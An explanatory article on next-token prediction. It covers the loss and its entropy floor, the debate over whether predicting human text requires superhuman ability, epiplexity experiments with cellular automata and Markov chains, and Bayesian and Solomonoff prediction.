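# Can next-token prediction produce near-optimal general behaviour? Training loss and inductive bias

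## What is next-token prediction, and what is in dispute?

Next-token prediction is the first and largest stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a short piece of text such as a word or part of a word. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer at each position is the token that follows.

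Researchers disagree about how capable training on next-token prediction can make a model, and about how much people can infer about a model's behaviour from its score on this objective. Both disagreements depend on what the score measures.

### Tokens, probabilities and generation

A token is the unit of text that a model reads and writes. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Depending on the tokenizer's design, a token may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. For any context, meaning the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary, and the probabilities add up to 1.

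Each of these is a conditional probability, the probability of a token given the tokens before it. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses the context "The food was", after which a model could put high probability on "delicious", "expensive" or "bland". No single next word is correct, so a good prediction matches how often each word follows such a context.

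Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the probability of a whole text. If a model gives the three tokens of a short text the probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, each given the tokens before it, the text has probability 0.01. A next-token predictor is therefore also a model of entire documents. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) shows that, conversely, a distribution over documents fixes the next-token probabilities after every opening it can produce. A next-token predictor gives these probabilities directly, while calculating them from the document probabilities would require adding up the probabilities of all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with the length of the text.

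To generate text, a program feeds the model a prompt, draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it and feeds the lengthened text back in. If the token drawn after "The food was" is "bland", the model next predicts what follows "The food was bland". The program repeats this until it draws an end marker or reaches a length limit. Researchers call this autoregressive generation.

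*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes generation, in which the model continues its own earlier output, from training, in which each prediction starts from the true preceding tokens, however poor the model's earlier predictions were. This training method is called teacher forcing. Because the whole text is already known, the model can make all its predictions for a passage in parallel, with a mask that hides the later tokens from each position. A passage of five tokens yields four predictions. The training loss measures performance only under teacher forcing.

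### The loss and its floor

The loss on a single token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that occurred. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits. The loss is 0 bits if that probability was 1, 1 bit if it was 0.5, and about 6.6 bits if it was 0.01, so confident mistakes produce large losses. Many papers use natural logarithms instead and report nats per token, as *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026) does for a model of particle jets. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

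The average of these single-token losses is the training loss, also known as cross-entropy or log loss. Cao and Vempala define it for documents of *n* tokens, where *p* is the true distribution of documents and *q* is the model:

$$L(q) = \frac{1}{n}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \bigl( -\log q(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}) \bigr)$$

This quantity is the model's mean loss per token in a document, averaged over all the documents that the true distribution might produce, each weighted by its probability.

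This quantity splits into two parts. The conditional probabilities of a document's tokens multiply to the probability of the document, so their logarithms add up to its logarithm, and *n* times the loss is simply the average of −log *q*(*x*). Adding and subtracting the average of log *p*(*x*) gives

$$n\,L(q) = H(p) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$$

with

$$H(p) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p} \log p(x), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p} \log \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

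The term *H*(*p*) is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities. It does not depend on the model. The other term, the KL divergence, is the extra loss that results when the model's distribution differs from the true one. It is zero only when the model gives every document its true probability, and it is never negative, so the loss cannot be lower than the entropy.

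For example, suppose only two tokens can follow a context, with true probabilities 0.7 and 0.3. A model that assigns exactly these probabilities has a loss of 0.515 bits when the more common token occurs and 1.737 bits when the other does. Its average loss is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.3 × 1.737 = 0.881 bits, which is the entropy. A model that assigns 0.5 to each token has a loss of 1 bit every time. This is 0.119 bits above the entropy, and that excess is the model's KL divergence.

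| Model's probabilities | Average loss (bits) | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.881 | 0.119 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.103 | 0.881 | 0.222 |

The model in the last row assigns 0.9 to the likelier outcome and 0.1 to the other, yet its loss is higher than that of the model that assigns them equal probabilities. Log loss penalises wrong probabilities, including too much confidence in the likelier outcome.

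Nobody knows the entropy of real text. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) points out that the loss on a given word does not show how much of it is entropy and how much is excess. To find out, one would have to ask people how they would continue the sentence. A loss of 1.7 bits on one token could come from a perfect predictor that met the rarer of two continuations, or from a poor predictor that gave an obvious continuation too low a probability. Researchers estimate the entropy indirectly by fitting a curve to the losses of increasingly large models and finding the constant that the curve approaches. This estimate assumes, as the same paper acknowledges, that a model would learn the language distribution perfectly if model and data grew without limit.

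### The data and what lies outside it

The formula gives the population loss, which is the average over all the text that the source could produce. Training reduces the average loss on a finite sample of that text. The two losses can differ, since a model could memorise its sample and still predict new text badly. Developers check for this by measuring the loss on held-out text from the same source. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, call success on this check statistical generalisation, and they take it as given that large language models achieve it.

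The source *p* is the training distribution, an idealisation that nobody can write down. It depends largely on what a developer chooses to collect and filter out. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the training data for the company's September 2026 model included more than 10 trillion tokens of text from general web pages, reference works, technical documentation, source code and material from partners. It also included text written by earlier OpenAI models, so "predicting human text", the usual shorthand in this debate, is now only roughly accurate.

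An out-of-distribution input is one that the training distribution would never or almost never produce. Reizinger and colleagues work with a toy language in which every string consists of some number of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s. A string in this language can begin with *aab* but never with *abaa*. With real text, almost any string might appear somewhere on the internet, so in practice the term covers inputs that are merely very rare.

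Training data never determine a single solution. The numbers 2, 4, 6 fit the rule "add two", but they also fit infinitely many other rules, and those rules give different next numbers. Inductive bias is whatever makes a training process more likely to reach one solution than others that fit the data equally well. In a language model it may come from the architecture (the layout of the network), the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) or the order of the data.

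### From base model to finished product

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token on a huge corpus. It produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or add five more questions, as if writing a quiz sheet.

Post-training covers all training after pretraining. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) documents a full sequence for one openly published model. The developers pretrained the model on 7.1 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. They then used supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on chosen examples of good responses, followed by direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. After that they used reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a scoring procedure grades them, and training makes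 high-scoring responses more likely.

The order of post-training stages varies, and developers can skip stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions and includes examples of both. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before preference optimisation, while a version of OLMo 3 went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no fine-tuning on examples.

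Supervised fine-tuning still minimises the next-token loss, but on different text, while reinforcement learning has a different objective. After reinforcement learning, a model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities are no longer forecasts of the next token in a document. "Next-token predictor" can therefore describe either how a model produces its output or what it was trained to do, and people who argue over the phrase do not always mean the same thing.

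### The two disputed claims

Near-optimal prediction means a population loss close to the lowest possible. Near-optimal behaviour means doing almost as well at a task as any system could. For example, if a corpus contains only chess games between beginners, a perfect predictor of that corpus assigns each blunder the probability with which beginners commit it. A program that draws its moves from those probabilities plays as badly as a beginner, even though the predictions are optimal.

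The model that training finds can also differ from one with the lowest possible loss. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* proves that the true distribution has the lowest cross-entropy, but adds that no one can hope to reach this optimum in practice. The optimiser may fail to find the best parameters, the data are finite, and the network may be unable to represent the true distribution. The optimum is still the best that language modelling could achieve.

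The first disputed claim is that next-token prediction rewards abilities beyond those of any human writer, so a model could keep lowering its loss by acquiring them. *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, makes this claim about GPTs, OpenAI's family of language models. It argues that the intelligence useful for predicting a text is not limited to that of the text's writer. The opposing view is that a model learning to imitate human text has no use for abilities that humans lack. The claim is about the task, not about how far any actual model gets. One critic who commented under the essay accepted that the task has no upper limit of difficulty, but objected that we can infer very little from this about what a given GPT will learn.

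The other claim is that the loss a model reaches determines how it behaves. Strictly, this means that two models with the same loss would behave alike, even on inputs unlike their training text. A looser version is used to predict how a model will respond to a new input. A commenter on *Four usages of loss in AI*, an Alignment Forum post about ambiguities in the word "loss", describes doing this for GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The commenter assumes that the model has certain knowledge and reasoning abilities, then asks what the best next-token prediction would be for a system that had them. The commenter offers this as a best guess and does not say that the method always works.

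Reizinger and colleagues reject the strict version. They argue that models can have equal loss, with zero or almost zero KL divergence between them, and still behave in markedly different ways. They call this non-identifiability. Because the loss does not distinguish such models, inductive bias must account for the behaviour that appears. This is consistent with the view that the objective does not limit models to human-level ability. Achieving the lowest loss might require superhuman skill at predicting ordinary text and still leave open what a model does with strange text.

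Outside the research literature, people usually argue about whether AI systems are "just next-token predictors". Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes a typical exchange. The journalist Kelsey Piper had pointed out that today's systems also undergo fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which scores responses using people's judgements. Her readers replied that these were additions to a machine that still basically runs on next-token prediction.

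The training stages that follow pretraining make it harder to use the best current models as evidence about next-token prediction. Anthropic reports that its Claude Opus 5 went through post-training and fine-tuning after pretraining, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the company's reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and presents the model as the product of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. Such a score shows what the whole sequence of training can achieve, but does not by itself show that prediction alone would take a model beyond human ability. It also cannot show that the pretraining loss determines behaviour, because the later stages changed the model's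 behaviour.

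## Does predicting human text require more than human ability?

Many people think a language model trained to predict human text cannot become more capable than the people who wrote that text. They argue that once the model matches those writers perfectly, its loss cannot fall any further, so more training cannot make it more capable.

*Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* describes a guest at a housewarming party who argued that GPT-N could not exceed human capabilities, then dropped the argument a few minutes later. A commenter on *GPTs are predictors not imitators* had also heard skilled Google engineers say that even huge networks must stop at human level because the internet is at human level. Patel suggested in the interview *Ilya Sutskever* that prediction might match human performance without surpassing it. Sutskever, an OpenAI cofounder and its chief scientist at the time, disagreed.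 He said that to predict the next token well, a model has to understand the reality that produced it, including the writer's thoughts, feelings and ideas.

Understanding a writer might still take no more ability than the writer had. Refuting the ceiling argument requires showing that predicting a text can be harder than writing it.

### Texts that are harder to predict than to write

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, argued in *GPTs are predictors not imitators* (April 2023) that predicting human text requires more than human ability. A writer can put down whatever comes to mind, but a predictor has to give high probability in advance to the words the writer will choose, and it may lack information the writer has.

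Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. To write an entry, someone picks two primes, such as 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8,633, 89, 97". A model that has just read 8,633 can predict the next number only by factoring. Trying small divisors is enough for a number this size. With primes several hundred digits long, a computer can still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but no publicly known method for ordinary computers can recover them from the product in any practical time. A model that cannot factor has to spread its probability over all the primes that might come next, which for a 300-digit prime gives a loss of almost 1,000 bits. For a model that can factor, the loss is at most one bit, because it only has to guess which of the two primes comes first. Reaching the lowest possible loss on this page therefore requires factoring,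 which the writer never had to do.

Predicting the primes is hard because their product comes first. If the primes came first, the model would only have to multiply them. Tom Shlomi, another commenter on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, observed that ordinary texts often report an outcome before the events that led to it, as when a chess record names the winner above the list of moves.

Yudkowsky's other examples are closer to everyday text. The results section of a scientific paper contains measurements that the researchers copied down from their experiment and did not have to predict. A news story may report an event nobody could have predicted. Some writers spend hours or days on a passage, while the model has to predict each token in a fixed number of computational steps, one for each layer of the network. Yudkowsky guessed at about 200 for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.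 Writers also make mistakes, and predicting a mistake requires an accurate enough picture of the writer. Text sampled from a model that can do this still contains the mistakes, as with the perfect predictor of beginners' chess.

Sutskever used a murder mystery to make a similar point in a 2019 talk, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) quotes. Near the end of the novel, the text reveals the criminal's name. Sutskever argued that a model that can predict the name must have worked out from the evidence who committed the murder. Finzi and colleagues add that the novelist may have chosen the murderer first and written the clues to fit, and so never had to work this out.

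The example also shows that solving the case may reduce the loss very little. If six suspects seem equally likely, a model that has not solved the case incurs a loss of about 2.6 bits on the culprit's name. Removing that loss in a novel of 100,000 tokens lowers the average by 0.000026 bits per token. The real reduction would be larger, since a model that favoured the right suspect early on could also predict other passages better. A model could also name the culprit without following the clues, by learning which characters usually turn out to be guilty.

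### Is the task harder than being human?

Yudkowsky ends his essay with a stronger claim, calling it a "naked mathematical truth" that GPTs train on a harder task than being an actual human. Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, replied the next day that this comparison is a type error, because a task has no definite difficulty until someone specifies how well it must be done.

Kulveit argued that human brains also predict the signals from their senses. Predicting the activity in a person's retina perfectly would be as hard as predicting the internet perfectly, since what people see includes the readouts of particle colliders. The tasks can be compared by setting a threshold for performance on each, but Kulveit thought it told us little that predicting retinal signals well enough to live as a typical human is easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly. With realistic thresholds,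 neither task is harder than the other, because people would fail to predict text as well as GPT-4 did, and GPT-4 would fail at living a human life. Failing at a task that another system can do also doesn't make a system less intelligent overall, since even Kulveit's phone could store a random 50,000-digit number, which no human can memorise.

Yudkowsky replied that he had meant only that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. He had aimed the essay at people who believed in a human ceiling, and he agreed that it would be false to say that perfect text prediction is harder than perfect performance on the tasks humans evolved for. Kulveit accepted the conclusion about the ceiling but still rejected the step about difficulty. A later reviewer of *GPTs are predictors not imitators* accused Yudkowsky of making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged.

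Another commenter there restated the argument without comparing tasks. The objective still rewards improvement beyond human-level skill, because further improvement would still lower the loss. Yudkowsky needs only this point to answer the ceiling argument, and Kulveit did not dispute it.

### What the loss rewards and what training reaches

Kulveit also doubted that we can infer much about what a given GPT will learn from the task's difficulty, and this objection is more damaging. People would gain a great deal from predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but we learn nothing about human abilities from this. Brains and networks both have limited resources, and Kulveit expected them to spend those resources where each unit reduces error the most. A model with limited resources would spend little on a string that looks random and would take a great deal of computation to decode.

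In a comment on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a variant of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Anyone who could factor large numbers could break this encryption. Perfect play requires breaking it, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. Yet a program that ignores the encrypted message and plays at random wins a third of the time. If a trained program also wins a third of its games, we can't infer anything about its ability from the difficulty of perfect play. Christiano agreed that models would become much smarter than humans in the limit, but he thought that reaching GPT-4's actual loss was probably much easier than performing as well as a human at the things humans do.

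The list of primes works in the same way. A model that cannot factor can still learn that the first prime will be odd and shorter than the product. Once that prime has appeared, the model can find the other by division. Both abilities lower its loss without bringing it closer to factoring. Yudkowsky himself wrote that GPT would obviously not succeed with primes of significant size. The example proves that optimal prediction can require more than human ability, but no feasible model attains that optimum.

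Training on such a task can even produce a model that does badly what the writer did easily. Yudkowsky's *GPTs are predictors not imitators* also mentions lists of hashes. A hash function turns a text into a short string that looks random, and it is quick to compute and practically impossible to reverse. Suppose each entry in a list gives the hash first and the text after it. A ten-line program can write such a list by choosing a text, hashing it and printing the hash first. One commenter on the essay worked out what a language model would do instead. The model cannot predict the characters of the hash, so its best feasible forecast gives them all equal probability. When it generates an entry, it produces an arbitrary hash, cannot find a text that matches, and continues with an unrelated one. Someone replied that a model could gain slightly by guessing likely texts in advance and computing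 their hashes, but the first commenter answered that the gain would be too small for training to pick up.

These extreme cases leave open whether there are texts that are harder to predict than to write but still within a model's reach. (The separate objection that web text contains no superhuman answers to learn from concerns the content of the data.)

### Hidden variables

Finzi and colleagues turn the mystery novel and the list of primes into a general mathematical setting. A generator draws a string of *n* random bits, *Z*, and applies a function *f* that is short to write down and quick to compute. It then publishes the result, along with a copy of *Z* from which another function, *m*, has deleted *h* of the bits. The data are

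$$Y = (m(Z),\, f(Z)).$$

The generator never has to work backwards, because it starts with all of *Z*. A predictor sees only the incomplete copy and must give a probability to each possible result. The exact probability of some data *y* is a sum over every value that the hidden string could have had:

$$P(y) = \sum_{z} P(z)\, P(y \mid z).$$

With 300 hidden bits, this sum has 2³⁰⁰ terms, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A feasible predictor needs a method that takes less computation, such as inferring from the data it has already seen which hidden values remain plausible. Finzi and colleagues call this induction.

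Finzi and colleagues argue that other models trained to give the data high probability face the same problem, even if they do not work from left to right. By contrast, a generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns only to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real ones. Yudkowsky made the same comparison, arguing that a GAN could produce convincing lists of primes and their products by multiplying, without needing to factor.

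Finzi and colleagues prove that order can affect a predictor's total loss if one-way permutations exist. These are functions that shuffle the strings of *n* bits among themselves and are quick to compute but infeasible to invert. Their existence is a standard but unproved assumption in cryptography. A predictor with unlimited time has the same total loss whether the input or the output comes first. A predictor limited to polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, has a higher total loss when the output comes first, and the excess grows faster than log *n*.

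### Epiplexity

To measure how much a predictor has to contain, Finzi and colleagues introduce a quantity called epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". They fix a time limit *T* and consider every program that can, within that limit, both compute the probability of a dataset and generate samples from the same distribution. From these they choose the program *P*\* that minimises

$$|P| + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{1}{P(X)}\right],$$

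where |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, *X* is the whole dataset and the second term is the program's average total loss on it. A longer program earns its place only if it lowers the loss by more bits than it adds. The epiplexity of the data is the length of *P*\*, and the time-bounded entropy is the loss that remains. Put plainly, epiplexity is the amount of structure that the best feasible predictor has to store, and time-bounded entropy is what still looks random to it.

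| Data | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0101… or 1010…, with equal probability | low | low |
| Fair coin flips | low | high |
| Output of a secure pseudorandom generator | low | high |

A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string. Someone with unlimited time could try every seed and find that the string contains no more randomness than the seed. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) points out that no polynomial-time program can tell such a string from true randomness, so a model limited to polynomial time could learn nothing from it, and that what a model can learn from data therefore depends on its computing resources.

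Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. Their rough estimate is the area between a network's loss curve and its final loss. This area is large when the loss falls far and keeps falling for a long time. Their more rigorous method trains a student model on text sampled from a teacher model and adds up the KL divergence between the two models at every step. The rough estimate is usually several times larger, but both methods mostly rank datasets in the same order.

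These estimates measure what particular networks learned in training, but the definition of epiplexity does not depend on training. *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as an in-principle measure of how much structure is present, regardless of how learning is carried out. High epiplexity in this sense does not imply that a training run will find the structure.

### Two experiments on induction

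Both experiments hide information that the generator had, but that information is hard to recover in one experiment and easy in the other.

The case that takes more computation uses an elementary cellular automaton, a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that a fixed rule updates all at once. A cell's next value depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, each known by a number. Under Rule 30, a cell whose left neighbour is 0 becomes 1 if the cell itself or its right neighbour is 1. A cell whose left neighbour is 1 becomes 1 only if the cell itself and its right neighbour are both 0.

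Finzi and colleagues generated random rows of 32 cells and applied Rule 30 to each row four times. They then trained a three-layer transformer, the standard architecture for language models, to predict the final row from the starting row. They first gave the model the whole starting row, then repeated the experiment with the row's first *h* cells removed, for *h* up to 5.

In four steps, a cell can influence others up to four places away on either side. With five cells missing, 13 of the 32 cells in the result can therefore depend on the missing ones. A model that gave both values equal probability for each of those 13 cells would have a loss of 13 bits. The lowest possible loss is only 5 bits, because there are 32 ways to fill in the missing cells. To reach 5 bits, the model has to use the first cells of the result to narrow down what was missing, and then predict the rest from that.

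The trained models' loss converged to this floor of *h* bits. The compute needed to reach it grew exponentially with *h*, as one would expect if the network ran all 2ʰ possible starting rows forward and discarded those that conflicted with the cells seen so far. The evidence for this strategy comes from the loss curves and the compute, not from inspecting the network. Estimated epiplexity also rose as the model had more to infer. The program that generated the data only applied the rule and deleted some cells, without any such search.

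The computation required grows exponentially with the number of missing cells, which also limits such learning. On a longer row with 40 missing cells, the same strategy would have to track about a trillion candidates, making it impractical, like factoring large numbers.

The case that takes little compute uses Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. A table with eight rows, one for each current symbol, fully describes a chain with eight symbols. For each example, Finzi and colleagues drew a random table, generated a sequence of 512 symbols from it and hid *h* of the rows. The model received the incomplete table followed by the sequence.

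When the row for the current symbol is visible, the model can read the probabilities from the table. When the row is missing, the best it can do is infer them from the symbols that have followed the current one so far in the sequence. The generator never does this, because it has the full table. A three-layer transformer first learned to read the table and later learned to infer the missing rows. Its final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that does both. Epiplexity was higher when some rows were missing than when all or none were, because only a partly hidden table requires both methods.

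This experiment is the better answer to the ceiling argument, because within 3,000 training steps the model learned a method that its source did not contain. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no general limit on how much longer the best feasible predictor can be than the program that generated the data, though they have not proved this. The difference in length arises because compute is limited. With unlimited time, a predictor hardly longer than the generator could try every hidden value, run the generator forward on each and keep those that fit the data.

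### When the generator has more time than the predictor

Yudkowsky also pointed to text that took its writer longer to produce than the model has to predict it. Finzi and colleagues study an equivalent case, in which a cellular automaton runs for many steps and the model has to predict the final row directly.

The first experiment compared three rules, each applied 48 times to a row of 64 cells, with nothing hidden from the model. Rule 15 produces regular patterns, and the loss quickly fell to its minimum. With Rule 30, the loss did not fall at all. With Rule 54, it fell slowly and kept falling as compute increased, and epiplexity was highest. The programs that generate the three datasets are almost identical and equally short. The results differ because Rule 54 produces recognisable moving patterns, called gliders, which a model can learn to track without computing every step. Rule 30 is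 chaotic, and the model had no such shortcut. A demanding prediction task can therefore teach a model a great deal, as with Rule 54, or nothing, as with Rule 30.

Finzi and colleagues then applied Rule 54 for 64 steps and trained two kinds of transformer. The direct models had to predict the final row directly, while the looped models first wrote out intermediate rows, producing 16 rows in total, one for every four steps. As compute increased, the direct models predicted better and their epiplexity rose, presumably because they learned more kinds of glider and more about glider collisions. Beyond a certain amount of compute, the looped models suddenly did better, and epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these models had learned the simple rule itself and applied it repeatedly.

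A predictor with too little compute to repeat the generator's work may need concepts, such as gliders, that appear nowhere in the generating rule. This does not mean that the predictor outperforms the generator. The combined length of the program and the remaining loss fell when the simple rule replaced the more elaborate program, so the elaborate program was the worse description of the data. Finzi and colleagues consider this drop unusual, and expect additional compute to reveal more structure in natural data.

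### From small programs to human writers

These experiments refute the general principle behind the ceiling argument, that a predictor never needs to compute anything its source did not. Because the sources were short programs with known rules, the experiments do not measure how often predicting human text requires such extra computation. The extra structure a predictor learns also may not be useful for anything else.

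Finzi and colleagues did test for usefulness with records of human chess games. They trained some models on the moves followed by the final board, and others on the final board followed by the moves. A model that has seen the moves can work out the board by following them. Working from the board to the moves is harder, and the board-first models had a higher loss and also a higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples of each new task, they did about as well as the moves-first models at solving chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead. The harder prediction task thus helped on one of the two tests, even though it produced a worse loss. Finzi and colleagues warn that epiplexity counts structure regardless of its content, so a model may learn a great deal that is irrelevant to a given task. (Whether a chess model can play better than the games it learned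 from is another matter.)

The source of a language model's abilities is also an open question. In his comment on *GPTs are predictors not imitators*, Christiano asked whether a model's most useful thinking is the internal work of predicting what a human would say, or the human reasoning it reproduces in its predictions. He suggested comparing a model that predicts the outcome of a news story directly with the same model predicting the words of a person who reasons step by step about what will happen. If the step-by-step version does better, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. In 2023, Christiano thought that each version was better in some ways. Direct prediction drew on the model's tacit knowledge of news stories, but he expected imitation of human reasoning to be more useful for most economically valuable work. Kulveit also expected a mixture,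 in which models discover some methods because they help with prediction and absorb others because human text already reflects them.

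## What would a perfect next-token predictor do?

A model with the lowest possible population loss would give every continuation its true probability. Documents come from many sources, and the opening of a document is rarely enough to identify its source, so a perfect predictor has to infer the source from the text so far. The loss determines exactly how this inference must work, even though its formula has no term for sources.

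### Two coins

Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, tosses it several times and records the results, but not which coin they picked. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 20%. The training data consist of millions of these records.

Four out of five records that begin with heads come from coin A. Among all the records that begin this way, the second toss is therefore heads in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of cases. A model that gives heads any other probability at this point has a higher average loss. The same calculation works for every later toss. For a record that begins with two heads and a tail, it gives these values:

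| Tosses so far | Probability that the coin is A | Probability that the next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| heads | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| heads, heads | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| heads, heads, tails | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The tail cancels one of the heads, because the two coins have opposite biases of the same size.

The general case follows the same steps. Let each source *s* supply a share *w*ₛ of the training sequences, and let *p*ₛ(*x*) be the probability that it produces the sequence *x*. The training distribution is then a mixture of the sources:

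$$p(x) = \sum_s w_s\, p_s(x).$$

The loss is lowest when the model's distribution equals *p*. To get the forecast for token *t*, divide the probability of the sequence up to and including that token by the probability of the sequence before it, written *x*₍<t₎:

$$p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = \sum_s \frac{w_s\, p_s(x_{<t})}{p(x_{<t})}\; p_s(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

The fraction is the posterior probability of source *s*, which is its original share adjusted for how well it predicted the tokens so far. The best forecast is the average of all the sources' forecasts, weighted by these probabilities. A predictor that makes this forecast is called a Bayesian mixture predictor. Nobody has to program Bayes' rule into the model, because minimising the loss requires it. Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, credit the result to Ortega and colleagues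 (2019) and stress that it holds only if the network can represent the mixture and training finds it.

Not knowing the source adds little to the total loss. On the record of two heads and a tail, the mixture predictor has a total loss of 3.64 bits, while a predictor that knew the coin was A would have 2.97 bits. The gap never exceeds 1 bit, however long the record grows, because the mixture gives every record at least half the probability that coin A gives it. In general, the total extra loss is at most log₂(1/*w*ₛ). For a source that supplies one document in a thousand, this limit is about 10 bits over the whole document, so the average extra loss per token shrinks towards zero as the document gets longer.

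A source's share also determines how much evidence the predictor needs to favour that source. If 1% of the records came from coin A, a record would have to open with four heads in a row before A became the likelier coin. The predictor can never give any weight to a source with a share of zero.

### Why examples in a prompt help

The forecasts in the table change from toss to toss while the model's parameters stay the same. Language models show the same kind of adaptation, which researchers call in-context learning. Given a few English words, each followed by its French translation, a model will usually translate the next English word. Very few kinds of document contain several such pairs and then leave the next word untranslated, so the examples shift almost all the weight to sources that translate.

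Experiments with simple sources support this explanation. Genewein and colleagues describe in their review how Mikulik and colleagues trained LSTMs, networks that keep a running memory of their input, on sequences of coin tosses. The trained networks' predictions matched those of the exact Bayesian predictor on new sequences, and their internal states corresponded to that predictor's running counts of heads and tails.

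The evidence from large language models is less favourable. Falck and colleagues tested them for a property that a Bayesian predictor must have when the order of the data carries no information. Its current forecast must equal the average of its possible forecasts one step later. In the coin example, the forecast after one head is 0.68. The next toss will either raise it to 0.765, with probability 0.68, or lower it to 0.5, with probability 0.32, and the average of the two is again 0.68. The leading language models systematically violated this rule. Genewein and colleagues reply that the theory describes only a model at the optimum, and that real models merely approximate it. (An approximation that is good on average can still be poor for rare sources, as Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, prove.)

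### Every program as a hypothesis

The mixture predictor for two coins is useless for predicting chess games. To predict any sequence, we would want a mixture that includes every source. Ray Solomonoff proposed one in 1964, and his method, Solomonoff induction, is now the standard theoretical ideal of prediction.

Its hypotheses are all the programs that a universal Turing machine can run. Such a machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation. Each program has a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits. This is the chance of producing that program by tossing a fair coin for each bit, so a particular 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. The weight of a sequence *x* is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it:

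$$M(x) = \sum_{g\,:\,U(g) = x*} 2^{-|g|}.$$

Here *U* is the machine, *g* is a program, |*g*| is its length, and *x*\* stands for any output that starts with *x*.

To predict the next symbol, Solomonoff induction discards every program whose output conflicts with the data and compares the weights of the programs that remain. After 010101, both "repeat 01 forever" and "print 010101, then print zeros forever" remain, but the second has less weight because it takes more bits to write. This is a precise form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The weighted mixture of programs also covers random sources such as coin flips, because part of a program can list the random choices.

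Solomonoff proved that the predictions converge to the truth for any source μ whose probabilities a computer can calculate:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim\mu} \sum_{a} \bigl( M(a \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(a \mid x_{<t}) \bigr)^2 \;\le\; K(\mu)\,\ln 2.$$

The left-hand side is the sum, over an infinitely long sequence, of the squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities of each possible next symbol *a*. *K*(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the source, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. If that program has 1,000 bits, the total squared error is at most 693. With sequences of zeros and ones, a forecast that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to this total, so forecasts at least that bad occur at most about 35,000 times on average in the whole infinite sequence.

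A short argument shows why some such limit must exist for a source without randomness. Suppose a program of *N* bits generates a sequence of zeros and ones, and the predictor always chooses the symbol with more weight. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the true program always keeps its weight of 2⁻ᴺ, so the predictor can be wrong at most *N* times.

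The guarantee has gaps. It does not tell anyone when the last large error will occur, and for a complicated source the limit may be too high to be useful. Program lengths also depend on the programming language. Switching languages changes *K*(μ) by at most a fixed number of bits, but that number can be large. (Some researchers also fear that short programs could contain hostile reasoners, which is a concern about a predictor's aims.)

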